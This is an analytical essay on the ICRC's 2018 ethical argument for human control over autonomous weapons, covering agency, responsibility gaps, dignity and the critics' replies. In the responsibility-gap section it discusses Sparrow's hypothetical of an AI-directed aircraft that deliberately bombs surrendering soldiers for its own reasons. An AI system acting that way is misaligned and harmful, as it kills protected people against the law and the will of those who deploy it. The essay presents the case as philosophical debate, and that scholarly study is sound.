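# The ICRC's ethical case for human control over autonomous weapons

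## The ICRC, the weapons and the origin of the 2018 report

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian organisation in Geneva that protects and assists victims of armed conflict and promotes the law of war. Since 2011 it has taken part in the international debate on autonomous weapon systems (AWS), which select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention after a person activates them. In *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), the ICRC held that people must keep control over weapons and the use of force to comply with the law and to satisfy ethical concerns. In 2021 it asked states for binding rules, including a ban on AWS that target people.

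It matters in practice whether the case for such rules is mainly ethical or legal. If the only problem with AWS is that they make unlawful mistakes, better machines could solve it, but an ethical objection to how the weapons work could still apply to a machine that never struck an unlawful target.

### The ICRC and its mandate

The ICRC was founded in 1863. It is an association under the Swiss Civil Code, with 15 to 25 members, all Swiss citizens, who choose their own successors. It also has international legal personality and a status equivalent to an international organisation's. States adopted the first Geneva Convention in 1864 on the ICRC's initiative, as it recounts in *Our mandate and mission*. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 now bind every state. Those four conventions and their Additional Protocols form the core of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs how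 parties fight armed conflicts and whom they must spare.

Under its *Statutes of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2025), the ICRC works for the "faithful application" of IHL, takes note of complaints about breaches, spreads knowledge of the law and prepares "any development thereof". The last task allows it to propose new rules on a weapon, but only states can negotiate and adopt treaties. The main forum for AWS has been the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty framework in Geneva. States have discussed AWS there since 2014 and decide by consensus. The ICRC speaks at these meetings and submits papers, but has no vote.

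Its view still carries weight, partly because states tasked it with watching over IHL, and partly because of its record. It appealed against chemical weapons in 1918, and later campaigned against blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines before states prohibited them. It is neutral in conflicts, and its staff work among people injured by weapons. When the ICRC called for new rules on AWS in May 2021, Defense One (2021), an American defence news outlet, reported that experts expected the call to reshape the international discussion, and pointed to the organisation's "unique standing among governments".

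That standing is clearest on questions of law. The mandate also leaves room for ethics. The preamble to the Statutes commits the ICRC to "universal humanitarian principles" as well as to humanitarian law, and Article 4 allows it to consider any question that calls for examination by a neutral and independent institution. But no treaty makes the ICRC an authority on morals. When it tells states what IHL requires, it speaks as the body they charged with promoting that law, whereas it has to persuade them of its ethical claims by argument.

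### What counts as an autonomous weapon

From 2016 to 2018 the ICRC's working definition of an autonomous weapon system (AWS) was "any weapon system with autonomy in its critical functions". *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the report of an expert meeting, explains that these functions are selecting a target (searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking it) and attacking it (using force against, neutralising, damaging or destroying it). Under this definition, a weapon that can do both without human intervention is an AWS.

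This definition depends on what the person does, not on how sophisticated the machine is. The ICRC argued that a weapon raises the same legal and ethical questions whether it is called "highly automated" or "fully autonomous". The speakers who discussed terminology at the 2016 meeting agreed that no clear line separates the two.

Some participants found the definition too broad because it covers weapons that states already use and regard as lawful, and one said that states would need a narrower definition before they could agree on regulation. The ICRC replied that it was not proposing the definition as the basis for a prohibition. It included existing weapons so that experience with them could show where limits on autonomy should lie. Others liked the approach for its simplicity. In a statement to the CCW, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2018), a group of scientists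 and scholars, applauded the focus on critical functions. When the ICRC later called for prohibitions, people again objected that the definition was too broad, and the ICRC responded by seeking a ban on some AWS and restrictions on the rest.

In its position paper of 12 May 2021, the ICRC (2021) reworded its definition of AWS to weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". The paper explains that a person activates or launches the weapon, and its sensors then take in information from the surroundings, such as heat, shape, movement or radar signals. When that information matches a target profile, the match triggers the strike. A target profile is a generalised description of a type of target; the British disarmament group Article 36, in *Target profiles* (2020), defined it as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force. Neil Davison, an ICRC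 adviser who drafted the 2018 report, gives the shape of a military vehicle and the movement of a person as examples in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*.

The user therefore does not choose, and may never know, the specific person or object that the weapon will strike, or the exact time and place. So the ICRC's test for telling an AWS from other weapons is whether a person chose the specific target.

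The old and new wordings cover much the same weapons. One advantage of the newer wording is that "apply force" can also describe policing, which raises many of the same ethical questions, whereas "attack" is a technical term of IHL. More recent papers use "select and engage", and the ICRC (2026) writes "without further human intervention", which makes explicit that a person has already intervened once, by activating the weapon.

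The definition does not require artificial intelligence. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the ICRC noted that an AWS can be technically rudimentary. The ICRC also excluded systems that are autonomous only in navigation, and software that helps people decide whom or what to attack.

Several kinds of AWS have been in service for years. Guns such as the Phalanx protect warships by firing at incoming missiles. A speaker at the 2016 meeting described how a similar system for land bases, the Counter-Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar system (C-RAM), works. A computer uses constant updates on the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft to work out where the gun may fire. A commander decides when to switch the system on. It then detects, tracks and shoots at incoming rounds by itself, while the commander watches and can shut it down. Bullets that miss self-destruct.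 Such weapons are useful because they react quickly, when an incoming munition may leave a human gunner no time to respond.

Loitering munitions are small armed aircraft that circle over an area in search of a target. Some have autonomous modes for use against military radars. In these modes, the operator sets the search area and duration, and the munition compares what its sensors pick up with stored signatures and attacks when it finds a match. Many similar aircraft are not AWS, because a remote operator picks the target. One example from the ICRC's 2016 report, the Tactical Advanced Recce Strike, had a range of 200 km, four hours of flying time and a 20 kg warhead, and a person controlled its target selection and attack. The ICRC observed in 2021 that a software upgrade, or merely a change of military doctrine, could turn many remote-controlled systems into autonomous ones.

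Mines are the oldest and crudest case. Whoever lays a mine knows where it is but cannot know who or what will set it off, or when. The American CAPTOR, a more elaborate sea mine, is tethered to the seabed and releases a torpedo when it detects a submarine's acoustic signature. Its users cannot communicate with it once it is in place.

According to the ICRC's 2025 paper, militaries generally use AWS other than mines only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and almost always with a human supervisor who can step in. Anti-personnel AWS are those whose designers or users intend them to apply force directly to people. In 2021 the only ones the ICRC knew to be in use were anti-personnel landmines. At some borders and bases, armies had installed "sentry guns" that could pick out human targets autonomously, but to the ICRC's knowledge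 an operator still had to authorise each use of force.

### The rules of war that bear on AWS

IHL's general rules on attacks apply to AWS, although it does not mention them. The most basic is distinction, which requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives at all times, and to direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities.

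Proportionality forbids an otherwise lawful attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Under the rule of precautions, attackers must take constant care to spare civilians. They must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose means that reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack when they learn that the target is not military.

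Combatants, too, may not be attacked once they are *hors de combat* (French for "out of the fight") through surrender, wounds, sickness or capture. A soldier can enter this state within seconds, and recognising it may take interpretation. Even a white flag has no single agreed meaning. The ICRC lists France and Belgium among the states that read it as surrender, and the United States and Canada among those that read it as a wish to negotiate.

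Objects can also change status. A school becomes a military objective if troops fire from it and stops being one when they leave. Other objects, such as warships and military radars, are military objectives by nature, and their status rarely changes. A target profile for a military radar is therefore likely to remain legally accurate while the weapon is searching, which is much harder to say of a profile for a person.

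These duties fall on people. Additional Protocol I of 1977 addresses several of the precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the ICRC insists that a machine cannot take them over. A soldier with a rifle can apply the rules to the person in the sights, but the user of an AWS has the harder task of applying them at activation to every strike the weapon might carry out, across the whole area and period of its operation. The ICRC therefore treats each strike as an attack that begins at activation, though it acknowledges that experts disagree about when an attack starts.

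### From the expert meetings to the report

The ICRC examined the technology and law of AWS before it focused on their ethics. Its first international expert meeting on AWS, in March 2014, covered technical, military, legal and humanitarian aspects. The second, held at Versoix, near Geneva, on 15 and 16 March 2016, brought together 14 individual experts and representatives of 20 states, including China, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its agenda included ethics, but in the same session as law, and much of the discussion concerned existing weapons and whether their users could comply with IHL.

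In a blog post that accompanied the 2018 report, the ICRC said that ethical questions had often seemed "something of an afterthought" in international talks. To address them directly, it held a round table in Geneva on 28 and 29 August 2017. No state sent a delegate. The philosophers included Robert Sparrow of Monash University, who had argued since 2007 that autonomous weapons open a gap in responsibility, and Alexander Leveringhaus and Anders Sandberg of Oxford. Joanna Bryson, Raja Chatila and AJung Moon came from artificial intelligence and robotics. Heather Roff, Wendell Wallach, Markus Kneer and Ilse Verdiesen also came from universities. Mary Wareham represented Human Rights Watch, which was campaigning for a ban, and three participants came from UN disarmament bodies. Five ICRC staff attended, three of them from the arms unit of its Legal Division.

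Davison, one of those three and then scientific and policy adviser in the arms unit, prepared the report. The ICRC published it on 3 April 2018 and submitted it to the CCW's group of governmental experts, which met from 9 to 13 April, as Arms Control Today (2018) noted when it reprinted the executive summary.

Several participants had already published arguments against AWS, and Ronald Arkin, the roboticist whom the report cites for the claim that such weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers, did not take part. Much of the research cited in the footnotes is also by participants, including Sparrow, Leveringhaus, Roff, Moon and Verdiesen. Agreement among the participants is therefore weak evidence that ethicists or soldiers in general agree, though this doesn't make the arguments wrong. The ICRC had somewhat broader evidence that the concern was shared, and listed more than 30 states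 that had raised ethical issues at CCW meetings.

### How to read the report

The ICRC describes the report as a summary of the round table, "supplemented by additional research", and says that the themes and conclusions reflect its own perspective, which the participants do not necessarily share. The report therefore mixes reported opinion, background research and the ICRC's own judgement, often within a page, and a sentence quoted as "the ICRC's view" may be one that the ICRC was only reporting.

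The report's wording usually shows whether the ICRC is making a claim or reporting one. The executive summary uses "It is argued that" to introduce the claim that a machine's selection of a human target offends against dignity, and the conclusions qualify the same claim with "according to this argument". Similarly, "many take the view" introduces the claim that people must not delegate decisions to kill to machines. The ICRC plainly takes both claims seriously, but in these sentences it is reporting them.

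In the passage on human control, the ICRC states a conclusion in its own name. It writes "From the ICRC's perspective" and asserts that ethical considerations parallel the legal requirement for a minimum level of human control. The statement at the start of the summary that human control must be maintained is also the ICRC's own conclusion.

Many sentences carry no such marker. For instance, the conclusions state that it is "not enough" to say that humans developed, deployed and activated a weapon. Since the ICRC published the text and took responsibility for its conclusions, the natural reading is that it endorses the text's unqualified claims. The blog post supports this reading on human agency, meaning a person's own deliberation and intent in a decision to use force. There the ICRC repeats the "not enough" sentence almost word for word, under the heading of its own perspective, and ranks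 human agency "foremost" among the ethical considerations relevant to policy. It mentions dignity only briefly, as a related concern, and refers readers to the report for the explanation.

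## Human agency and moral responsibility

The ICRC's leading ethical objection to AWS, raised in its 2018 report, is that the person who activates the weapon intends to switch it on, but that intent may not extend to the attacks that follow.

### The argument of 2018

The ICRC spreads its reasoning over several passages. In order, it runs as follows.

1. Only humans have responsibilities in relation to the use of force, so nobody can transfer responsibility for an attack to a machine or a computer program.
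2. To uphold that responsibility, the person who activates a weapon needs a direct link between their intent and the outcome. They must understand how the weapon will function and what will follow from activating it in those circumstances.
3. The user of an ordinary weapon, including a remote-controlled one, has this link because they choose a specific target. In the ICRC's example, they choose a specific armoured vehicle, at the corner of a particular street, now.
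4. The user of an AWS chooses a description (armoured vehicles with a certain technical signature), an area of so many square kilometres and a period of so many minutes or hours. They do not know exactly which vehicle the weapon will hit, where, or when.
5. The user's intent therefore does not reach the specific attack.
6. If people die in that attack, there may be a causal explanation, namely that they matched the signature. There may be no justification, meaning a reason for attacking them in those circumstances.
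7. People establish moral responsibility by giving such reasons. Autonomy in targeting risks blocking this process, so it needs limits.

The ICRC states its conclusion more firmly than its premises. It introduces the need for a direct link with "some argue", and the claim that intent does not extend to the attack with "it can be argued". But it concludes, without a similar qualifier, that removing human intent from a specific attack weakens moral responsibility.

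The report also compares autonomous weapons to landmines. People who lay mines do not decide when each one explodes, and the ICRC suggests that this could be a primitive way of delegating the decision to kill. The objection to delegating that decision therefore does not depend on artificial intelligence. Some experts would restrict the objection to machines that select between targets, which a mine does not do, but the ICRC thinks people can also delegate decisions to simple automated devices.

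The parallel with mines is less helpful for deciding what states should prohibit. States banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 largely because of the harm to civilians. The ban does not cover anti-vehicle mines, although the people who lay those do not know whom they will kill either.

Distance and delay alone do not break the link between a user's intention and the eventual strike. A cruise missile may travel a long way and strike well after launch, but its user intends it to hit a specific target at a specific time. The ICRC contrasts it with autonomous weapons for that reason.

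### Explanation, justification and liability

Militaries can hold to account the commander or operator who authorised the weapon's activation, or the programmers and manufacturers if it malfunctioned. The ICRC accepts that this deals with legal responsibility "to some extent", though courts might still find it hard to gather enough evidence or to convict someone who lacked the necessary knowledge or intent. The ICRC's moral objection would remain even if courts overcame these problems, because a state can hold someone liable for a death that the person cannot justify.

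Suppose a munition destroys a vehicle and its crew during an hour of autonomous operation. An engineer can use the weapon's logs to explain that it struck because the vehicle's shape and heat matched the target profile. The crew's relatives might ask the commander why these people had to die. The commander could answer that vehicles of this type were lawful targets and that the operation required closing the road to them. That may be a good reason, but it concerns a class of vehicles. The ICRC asks for a reason that also accounts for the circumstances of this attack, such as whether this vehicle was driving away from the fighting.

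The ICRC adds that giving people reasons makes them feel justly treated. It cites no study for this psychological claim, and people may feel satisfied with a bad reason or wronged despite a good one.

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on teams of humans and robot swarms, describes four gaps in responsibility. A "culpability gap" exists when no human can legitimately be blamed for a harm, and a "moral accountability gap" when the agents involved cannot explain to others why a decision was made. A gap in public accountability exists when citizens get no explanation from institutions, and one in active responsibility when no human is aware, capable or motivated enough to prevent the harm. The ICRC's point about justification concerns moral accountability. Naming a responsible commander in advance may close the culpability gap, but it does not explain why the decision was made.

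### The responsibility gap and its critics

The 2018 report also uses the phrase "responsibility gap", which comes from a debate mostly about blame. Andreas Matthias introduced the phrase in 2004 for harms from learning machines whose operation nobody can fully predict. The ICRC cites a 2014 chapter by Roff and an influential article by Sparrow, both participants in its round table, for the phrase's application to weapons.

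Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, imagines an aircraft directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. The machine does this for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome, and not because of a malfunction. A human who did the same would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should be put on trial for the machine's act.

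He considers three candidates for responsibility: the programmers, the commander and the machine. The programmers may have warned the buyers of the risk, and in any case they could not control or predict what a learning system would do. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for the acts of children who have left their care. The commander's orders influenced the machine's choice of target but did not determine it. It is hard to see how anyone could punish the machine.

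Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. Without that, he argues, armies treat their enemies "like vermin", and grieving relatives cannot learn who was responsible and why they acted. He accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody to blame, but objects to weapons that typically do so. In *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher quotes Sparrow's conclusion that using such weapons is unfair either to the potential casualties or to the officer who takes the blame. Danaher thinks the debate has neglected legal doctrine, which has long dealt with people who direct others to do wrong.

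Sparrow imagines an aircraft that has reasons of its own, which makes it very different from most of what the ICRC calls an AWS, a category broad enough to include mines. Sparrow concedes that if a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that it is hard to predict, the analogy with long-range artillery "may be close enough", and responsibility stays with the commander who accepted the risk. A loitering munition that searches for radars is unpredictable in this limited way, so by Sparrow's own reasoning the commander is responsible for the use of weapons like it.

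Sparrow's remark about mines is more useful to the ICRC. He suggests that anti-personnel mines are immoral partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding who gets killed. This objection applies to simple devices too.

Several critics argue that someone would still be to blame for killings by even advanced machines. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) respond to Sparrow's comparison of such machines with child soldiers, who are partly autonomous but not fully responsible for what they do. They reply that the adults who arm these children are clearly responsible for the killings, as Joseph Kony is for those by children in the Lord's Resistance Army. They consider it negligent to give a lethal task to an agent that isn't competent to perform it.

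Leveringhaus (2022) similarly argues in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* that people who deploy an AWS know it may misapply force and choose to impose that risk. According to *The Start Button Problem* (2025), a commander meets the usual conditions for blame if they could have refused to activate the weapon and could foresee that it might make errors. Himmelreich (2019) rejects the assumption in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* that commanders have no control over whether AWS inflict harm. If control means that the outcome depends on the commander's orders, a commander can have it without choosing each target.

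These replies are convincing on blame, at least for a commander who understood the risk. But the commander answers for imposing a risk, whether reasonably or recklessly. Foreseeing that a weapon might hit the wrong vehicle does not give anyone a reason for hitting the particular vehicle it hits.

Champagne and Tonkens's proposal in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* has the same limit. They agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for every action in a conflict, and suggest that a person of high standing could accept responsibility for the machines' actions by writing a "blank check". This guarantees that there is someone to hold responsible, but that person may know nothing about the attack.

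Other critics ask whether every death needs someone to blame. Simpson and Müller compare weapons with bridges. Engineers build a bridge to a required degree of reliability, its "tolerance level", an official inspects it, and drivers must respect the weight limit. If a bridge with a 5-ton limit collapses under a 7-ton truck, the driver is responsible, but if it collapses because of once-in-300-years rainfall, there may be nobody to blame. For AWS, public authorities would regulate design and manufacture, engineers would build to the tolerance level, and commanders would keep to the permitted conditions of use. A weapon might then, for example, attack one civilian for every 100 combatants without anyone being to blame. Simpson and Müller would allow this only if the weapon put civilians at less risk than an all-human army would and the risk were as low as technology permits. *Ethics of Artificial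 Intelligence* (2025), an overview of the field, likewise suggests that the real issue may be how risk is distributed.

Leveringhaus questions Sparrow's premise. In one tradition of moral philosophy, whether a killing is permissible depends on the target, who may be liable to attack because they are responsible for an unjust threat. Whether anyone can answer for the killing then matters much less. Leveringhaus also points out that states can answer for what individuals do. After US Staff Sergeant Robert Bales went on a shooting rampage in Afghanistan, the United States compensated those affected, although he had acted outside the chain of command.

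The central question is whether someone must be able to justify each attack or only the deployment of the weapon. If justifying the deployment is enough, a commander who weighed the risks properly has done what is morally required. The ICRC's argument depends on the stronger claim that each attack must be justifiable. Critics have not refuted that claim, but the ICRC does little to defend it beyond appealing to what the people under attack are owed, which is part of its argument from dignity.

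### Artillery and blind fire

If intent must extend to the individuals attacked, as the stronger claim holds, much ordinary fighting with weapons that nobody calls autonomous does not meet the requirement either. An artillery crew shelling enemy positions in a wood rarely knows who is there, and soldiers firing through smoke do not pick out the people they hit.

The ICRC writes that the user of an ordinary weapon chooses a specific target "or group of targets". An artillery crew, for example, chooses a group in a particular place at a particular moment, while the user of an autonomous weapon leaves the place and moment open within limits.

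| Weapon | What the user chooses | What the user may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled drone | This vehicle, here, now | Who is inside |
| Cruise missile | A specific target and time | What has changed since launch |
| Artillery | A place and a moment | Which people are there |
| Landmine | A place | Who or what will set it off, and when |
| Loitering munition in autonomous mode | A target profile, an area and a period | Which object will match, where and when |

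This difference matters morally. An observer can check the wood shortly before the guns fire, whereas the user of an AWS may have last assessed the area hours before a strike. But the AWS user can limit the kinds of object that are struck. A munition that responds only to certain radar signals should pass over a bus, while a shell hits whatever is beneath it. And if the area is small and the period short, the user may know as much about the eventual strike as a gunner does.

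In its October 2025 position paper, the ICRC said that using an autonomous weapon whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain would be "tantamount to blind firing", and that international humanitarian law rules it out. The comparison covers only such opaque systems. It does not apply to a weapon with a simple, well-tested target profile, even though the user of that weapon also does not know which object it will strike.

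The table shows real differences between AWS and widely accepted weapons in what users know and choose. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to a later article by Sparrow, therefore goes too far in calling the distinction illusory. However, these are differences of degree, and they support restrictions on how armies use AWS more readily than they support an objection to all AWS.

### The freedom not to fire

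The ICRC also makes an argument from agency that does not depend on blame. It cites Leveringhaus's book *Ethics and Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) for the point that a person controlling a weapon can still decide not to attack. Even if someone could program a weapon to identify enemy combatants, which the ICRC doubts, the weapon would attack whenever it detected a match. A soldier facing the same enemy might hold fire for ethical reasons, even if the target were lawful. In 2021 the ICRC repeated the point in its own name, writing that removing human agency from life-and-death decisions removes "the possibility for restraint".

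Some of this restraint may already be a legal duty. The ICRC interprets the principles of military necessity and humanity as forbidding more force against a lawful target than a legitimate military purpose requires. The ethical argument therefore concerns mercy beyond that duty, as when a soldier spares an enemy they could lawfully kill.

This is a real loss, and better sensors would not make up for it, since the weapon in the example identifies its targets perfectly. The size of the loss is unclear. The ICRC gives no evidence of how often soldiers spare lawful targets, and soldiers can also use their freedom to commit murder, as the Bales case shows. The user of an AWS can still decline to activate the weapon and, with some systems, call off an attack, but they lose the chance to respond to something about the particular person being targeted.

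In his 2022 chapter, Leveringhaus restates the argument as the claim that autonomous weapons leave humans unable to revise a decision to kill. He now holds that neither this argument nor those from responsibility and dignity show that the weapons are morally repugnant, though he still finds them problematic at present because they are unpredictable. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons*, an article in a military ethics journal, disputes that unpredictability justifies any blanket conclusion about these weapons, as opposed to limits on how, when and where armies use them.

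### Operators who lean on the machine

Keeping a human involved does not guarantee that the human exercises agency. The ICRC describes three difficulties in how people work with machines. The first is automation bias, where people trust a machine too much. The second is that people may be surprised when they have to resume control without fully understanding what the machine is doing. The third is the "moral buffer", where an operator comes to see the machine as a legitimate authority and shifts moral responsibility onto it.

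The report's evidence is uneven. It mentions an airliner that crashed after the autopilot failed and the pilot who had to take over did not understand the situation well enough to respond correctly. It also mentions drivers who relied too heavily on car "autopilots". These accidents illustrate overconfidence and surprise. For the claim that automation creates a moral buffer, the ICRC relies on a 2006 article by M. Cummings, who wrote more cautiously that highly automated decision aids "can possibly" have this effect. None of the examples involves a soldier shifting responsibility to a weapon.

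*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) discusses a related idea, "agency laundering", in connection with military decision aids. It means distancing oneself from a morally suspect action by blaming the algorithm, and it is wrong whether or not the person intended the action. A moral buffer changes how responsible an operator feels, whereas someone who launders their agency evades a responsibility they still have, so neither idea shows that responsibility has disappeared.

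These difficulties also affect weapons outside the ICRC's definition of an AWS. Sparrow described fighter pilots who see the battle as icons on a screen, which a computer classifies as hostile or not. The pilots make the final choice but depend on the computer's classification. The ICRC warned in 2018 that over-reliance on an algorithm's output would "diminish the meaning" of a human decision to attack. If the objection is that humans deliberate too little, it may apply as much to a pilot who approves each target after a glance as to the user of a carefully confined AWS.

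### Who makes the decision

The ICRC admits it cannot say at what point people have delegated a decision to a machine. It reports "differing perspectives" on this question and notes that some experts suggested states should instead agree on a minimum level of human control. It insists on a direct connection between the user's rationale and the consequences of the attack, but does not say how close that connection must be.

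The user of any AWS, including a gun that protects a warship from missiles, does not choose the specific target. If that alone breaks the link with human intent, the argument rules out every AWS. The ICRC does not want this conclusion, and says that preserving human agency "does not necessarily exclude autonomy in weapon systems". The link must then weaken by degrees, as the ICRC implies when it writes of eroding or diffusing responsibility. A vague boundary does not defeat the argument, but the ICRC still has to judge how much weakening is too much, and the 2018 report contains no such judgement.

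The ICRC's texts also appear to conflict on whether AWS replace human decisions. In 2018 the ICRC asked whether ethics could allow computer-controlled processes to replace human decision-making on the use of force. In 2021 it objected that AWS "in effect" substitute sensor, software and machine processes for human decisions about life and death. But in October 2025 it criticised proponents who describe AWS as making decisions, and wrote that the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack "is always made by a human".

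The texts are consistent if "decision" refers to different things in them. A person decides to activate the weapon, and thereby to attack whatever matches the profile within the area and period, but does not decide that this particular vehicle or soldier will be hit. The ICRC also states in the 2025 paper that users do not choose the specific person or object and that the system performs target selection. The earlier texts do not require a machine that literally decides, since sensors and software can determine who dies without deciding anything, as a mine does. The 2018 report often puts a machine's "decision" in quotation marks and calls the delegation functional.

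The texts also differ in purpose. The 2025 paper deals with international humanitarian law and sets ethics and accountability aside. By attributing the decision to a human, the ICRC prevents commanders from treating their legal duties as the machine's.

The ICRC treats each attack as starting when the weapon is activated, so one human decision covers every later strike. A critic can use this against the agency argument by saying that if the commander decided on all the attacks at activation, their intent extended to all of them. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, Michael Robillard argues that Sparrow's case against AWS rests on an incoherent assumption and that the weapons are not morally problematic in principle. His conclusion is easier to accept if nobody claims that the machine decides, because the choices that matter are then all human choices, which people can make well or badly.

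The ICRC's best reply is in its 2021 paper, which says that preserving human agency requires "effective human deliberation". The law can attribute a strike to a commander who never deliberated about the circumstances in which it took place. This reply preserves the agency argument but changes the objection. The fault now lies in a human decision that was too general for the strike that followed, so the slogan that machines must not make life-and-death decisions no longer describes the problem accurately. How general is too general depends on the case. An officer who activates a ship's gun for ten minutes against incoming missiles has thought about nearly everything it is likely to hit, but an officer who sends a munition to search a town for two days cannot have done so.

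## Human dignity, and the reply that results matter more

According to the dignity argument, a person killed in an attack is wronged if a machine selected them, even if the attack is lawful. This adds the victim's complaint to the ICRC's arguments about agency and responsibility, which concern what the user of a weapon must intend and justify.

The main objection to the dignity argument is that AWS would be more precise than weapons whose targets people choose, and would therefore spare civilians. If that is true, a ban that protects the dignity of soldiers could lead to more civilian deaths. The ICRC answered this objection differently in 2018 and 2021.

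### Heyns and the person as a target

In 2018 the ICRC wrote that it matters "not just if a person is killed or injured but how". The "how" includes how someone decides to attack. According to the argument, this process is as important as the result, and people who in effect delegate the decision to machines undermine the dignity of those the machines attack, including lawful targets.

The ICRC quotes Christof Heyns, who addressed a CCW meeting on 14 April 2016 as the UN's Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions. Heyns told states that letting machines determine when and where to use force reduces people to objects, to "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons" that cannot consider "whether there is no other way out". In a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, he had warned that such weapons might "denigrate the value of life itself".

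His phrase about another way out fits human rights law better than the law of war. Police may normally use lethal force only as a last resort, whereas soldiers may attack enemy combatants without first looking for a way to spare them. The ICRC holds, however, that soldiers may not use more force than they need. Heyns also called the use of force by unmanned systems an "affront to human dignity". But he was writing about law enforcement, as the Swiss diplomat Ariadna Pop points out on the ICRC's blog. The argument applies to war only if an enemy whom soldiers may lawfully kill still has a claim to be considered as an individual.

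Heyns took that step in a 2017 article on armed conflict. *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (Sharkey, 2018) summarises his case. He objected to AWS even if they complied with IHL as well as people do. He argued that a decision to target someone is arbitrary if no human has deliberated about it, and that the victim cannot appeal to the enemy's humanity. He added that AWS compromise the dignity of the people in whose name an army uses them, because those people lose the chance to make a moral decision. The ICRC's 2018 account of dignity omits this last claim and covers only the people whom an attack targets or endangers.

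The ICRC considers the dignity argument "particularly relevant to the relationship between combatants". The argument also applies to civilians, because attacks on military targets put them at risk even though nobody may target them. Putting combatants first is reasonable because distinction and proportionality protect civilians, while a soldier who has neither surrendered nor been wounded has little legal protection from attack. Any objection to a machine selecting that soldier as a target therefore has to rest mainly on ethics.

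The argument is weaker for civilians. When an artillery shell kills a bystander, nobody selected the bystander either. Civilians can demand that a commander weigh the risk to them before attacking. The user of an autonomous weapon can weigh that risk too, though less accurately if the weapon searches a large area for a long time.

### A wrong without a wound

Earlier campaigns against weapons were mostly about the weapons' effects. The ICRC appealed to states' "feeling of humanity" against poison gas in 1918, and later expressed revulsion at the "landmine carnage". People who treated the victims supplied much of the evidence in such campaigns. The ICRC recognises that the objection to autonomous weapons is different, because it concerns the process of using force as well as the results, and what that process reveals about the attitude to human life behind it.

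A missile causes the same injuries whether a pilot, a remote operator or an AWS launches it, so medical evidence cannot support the dignity objection. The ICRC's experience among the wounded gave its earlier appeals much of their authority, but it is of little help here. However, states can consider the objection before there are casualties, and engineers cannot answer it by improving sensors. The ICRC wrote that an AWS might be "highly predictable and reliable in attacking combatants" and still raise concerns about dignity.

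### How the ICRC derives dignity from agency

The 2018 report uses footnotes to give dictionary definitions of ethics, agency, predictability and reliability, but it does not define dignity. The ICRC infers the loss of dignity from the loss of agency rather than defending dignity separately. It argues that if the link between a human decision and its consequences becomes too diffuse, human agency weakens and dignity erodes with it. Retaining human agency, in its view, is "an acknowledgement of humanity" in the decision to use force. The ICRC reasoned the same way in 2021, writing that without effective human deliberation there is no recognition of the dignity of those affected.

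The claim that retaining human agency acknowledges the victim's humanity is too strong. A sniper who despises the enemy and picks out victims for amusement exercises full agency but shows them no respect. Human deliberation is at most necessary, not sufficient, for respecting a target's dignity.

The claim that losing agency undermines dignity is more plausible, but it makes the dignity argument depend on the agency argument. If a commander's general decision to attack whatever matches a target profile counts as sufficient deliberation, there is no loss of agency and so no loss of dignity. Dignity also provides no separate test of how much human control is enough. The ICRC describes the control that ethics requires as control that "preserves human agency and upholds moral responsibility", without mentioning dignity.

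The report's concerns about agency, responsibility and dignity are therefore not independent reasons. Anyone who rejects the first has little reason to accept the third. The dignity argument adds an account of who is wronged when a commander fails to deliberate. That failure could otherwise be a fault that concerns no one else, like carelessness that harms no one, but under the dignity argument it denies the victim something they had a claim to.

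### Death by bomb or shell

A natural objection is that nobody dies with dignity in war. A soldier torn apart by a shell hardly seems to die with more dignity than one shot by an AWS. Pop makes a philosophical version of this objection in her post on the ICRC's blog, published a week after the report. She distinguishes two philosophical traditions of thinking about dignity and argues that neither gives opponents of AWS the argument they need.

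One tradition treats dignity as a value that people have in themselves. Immanuel Kant held that people have it because they can recognise universal moral principles and act on them, a capacity he called autonomy. Opponents of AWS often use Kant's language when they say the weapons treat people as mere objects. Pop agrees that killing people against their will is incompatible with valuing their ability to choose. But missiles, drones and ordinary guns also kill people against their will, and she finds no argument in the literature that distinguishes AWS from them.

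In the other tradition, dignity is a rank. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that modern societies have tried to give every human being the respect they once reserved for the nobility. On this view, force from something of lower rank might be an insult. Pop objects that being killed by an animal, a bacterium or a virus would then violate human dignity. She also asks why an artificially intelligent machine must rank below humans, and suspects that the answer is mere preference for our own species.

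Her objection to the first tradition succeeds if the wrong is destroying the victim's autonomy, since every lethal weapon does that. But Kantians usually object to how the people who decide on an attack treat its victims, and this can differ between two attacks that do the same damage. The ICRC makes the same claim, so the horror of ordinary weapons doesn't refute it. The example of the virus is weaker still. Someone who sets a dog on a prisoner wrongs the prisoner, even though nobody wrongs the person a stray dog attacks. Similarly, an opponent of AWS can say that the people who deploy the machine insult its victims, without claiming that the machine does.

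The remaining part of the objection is that AWS are hard to distinguish from other weapons that kill people whom nobody has considered individually. A gunner shelling a wood, for example, does not deliberate about each soldier in it. Sharkey, who supports a ban on AWS, concludes that they offend against dignity in several ways but are not the only weapons that do.

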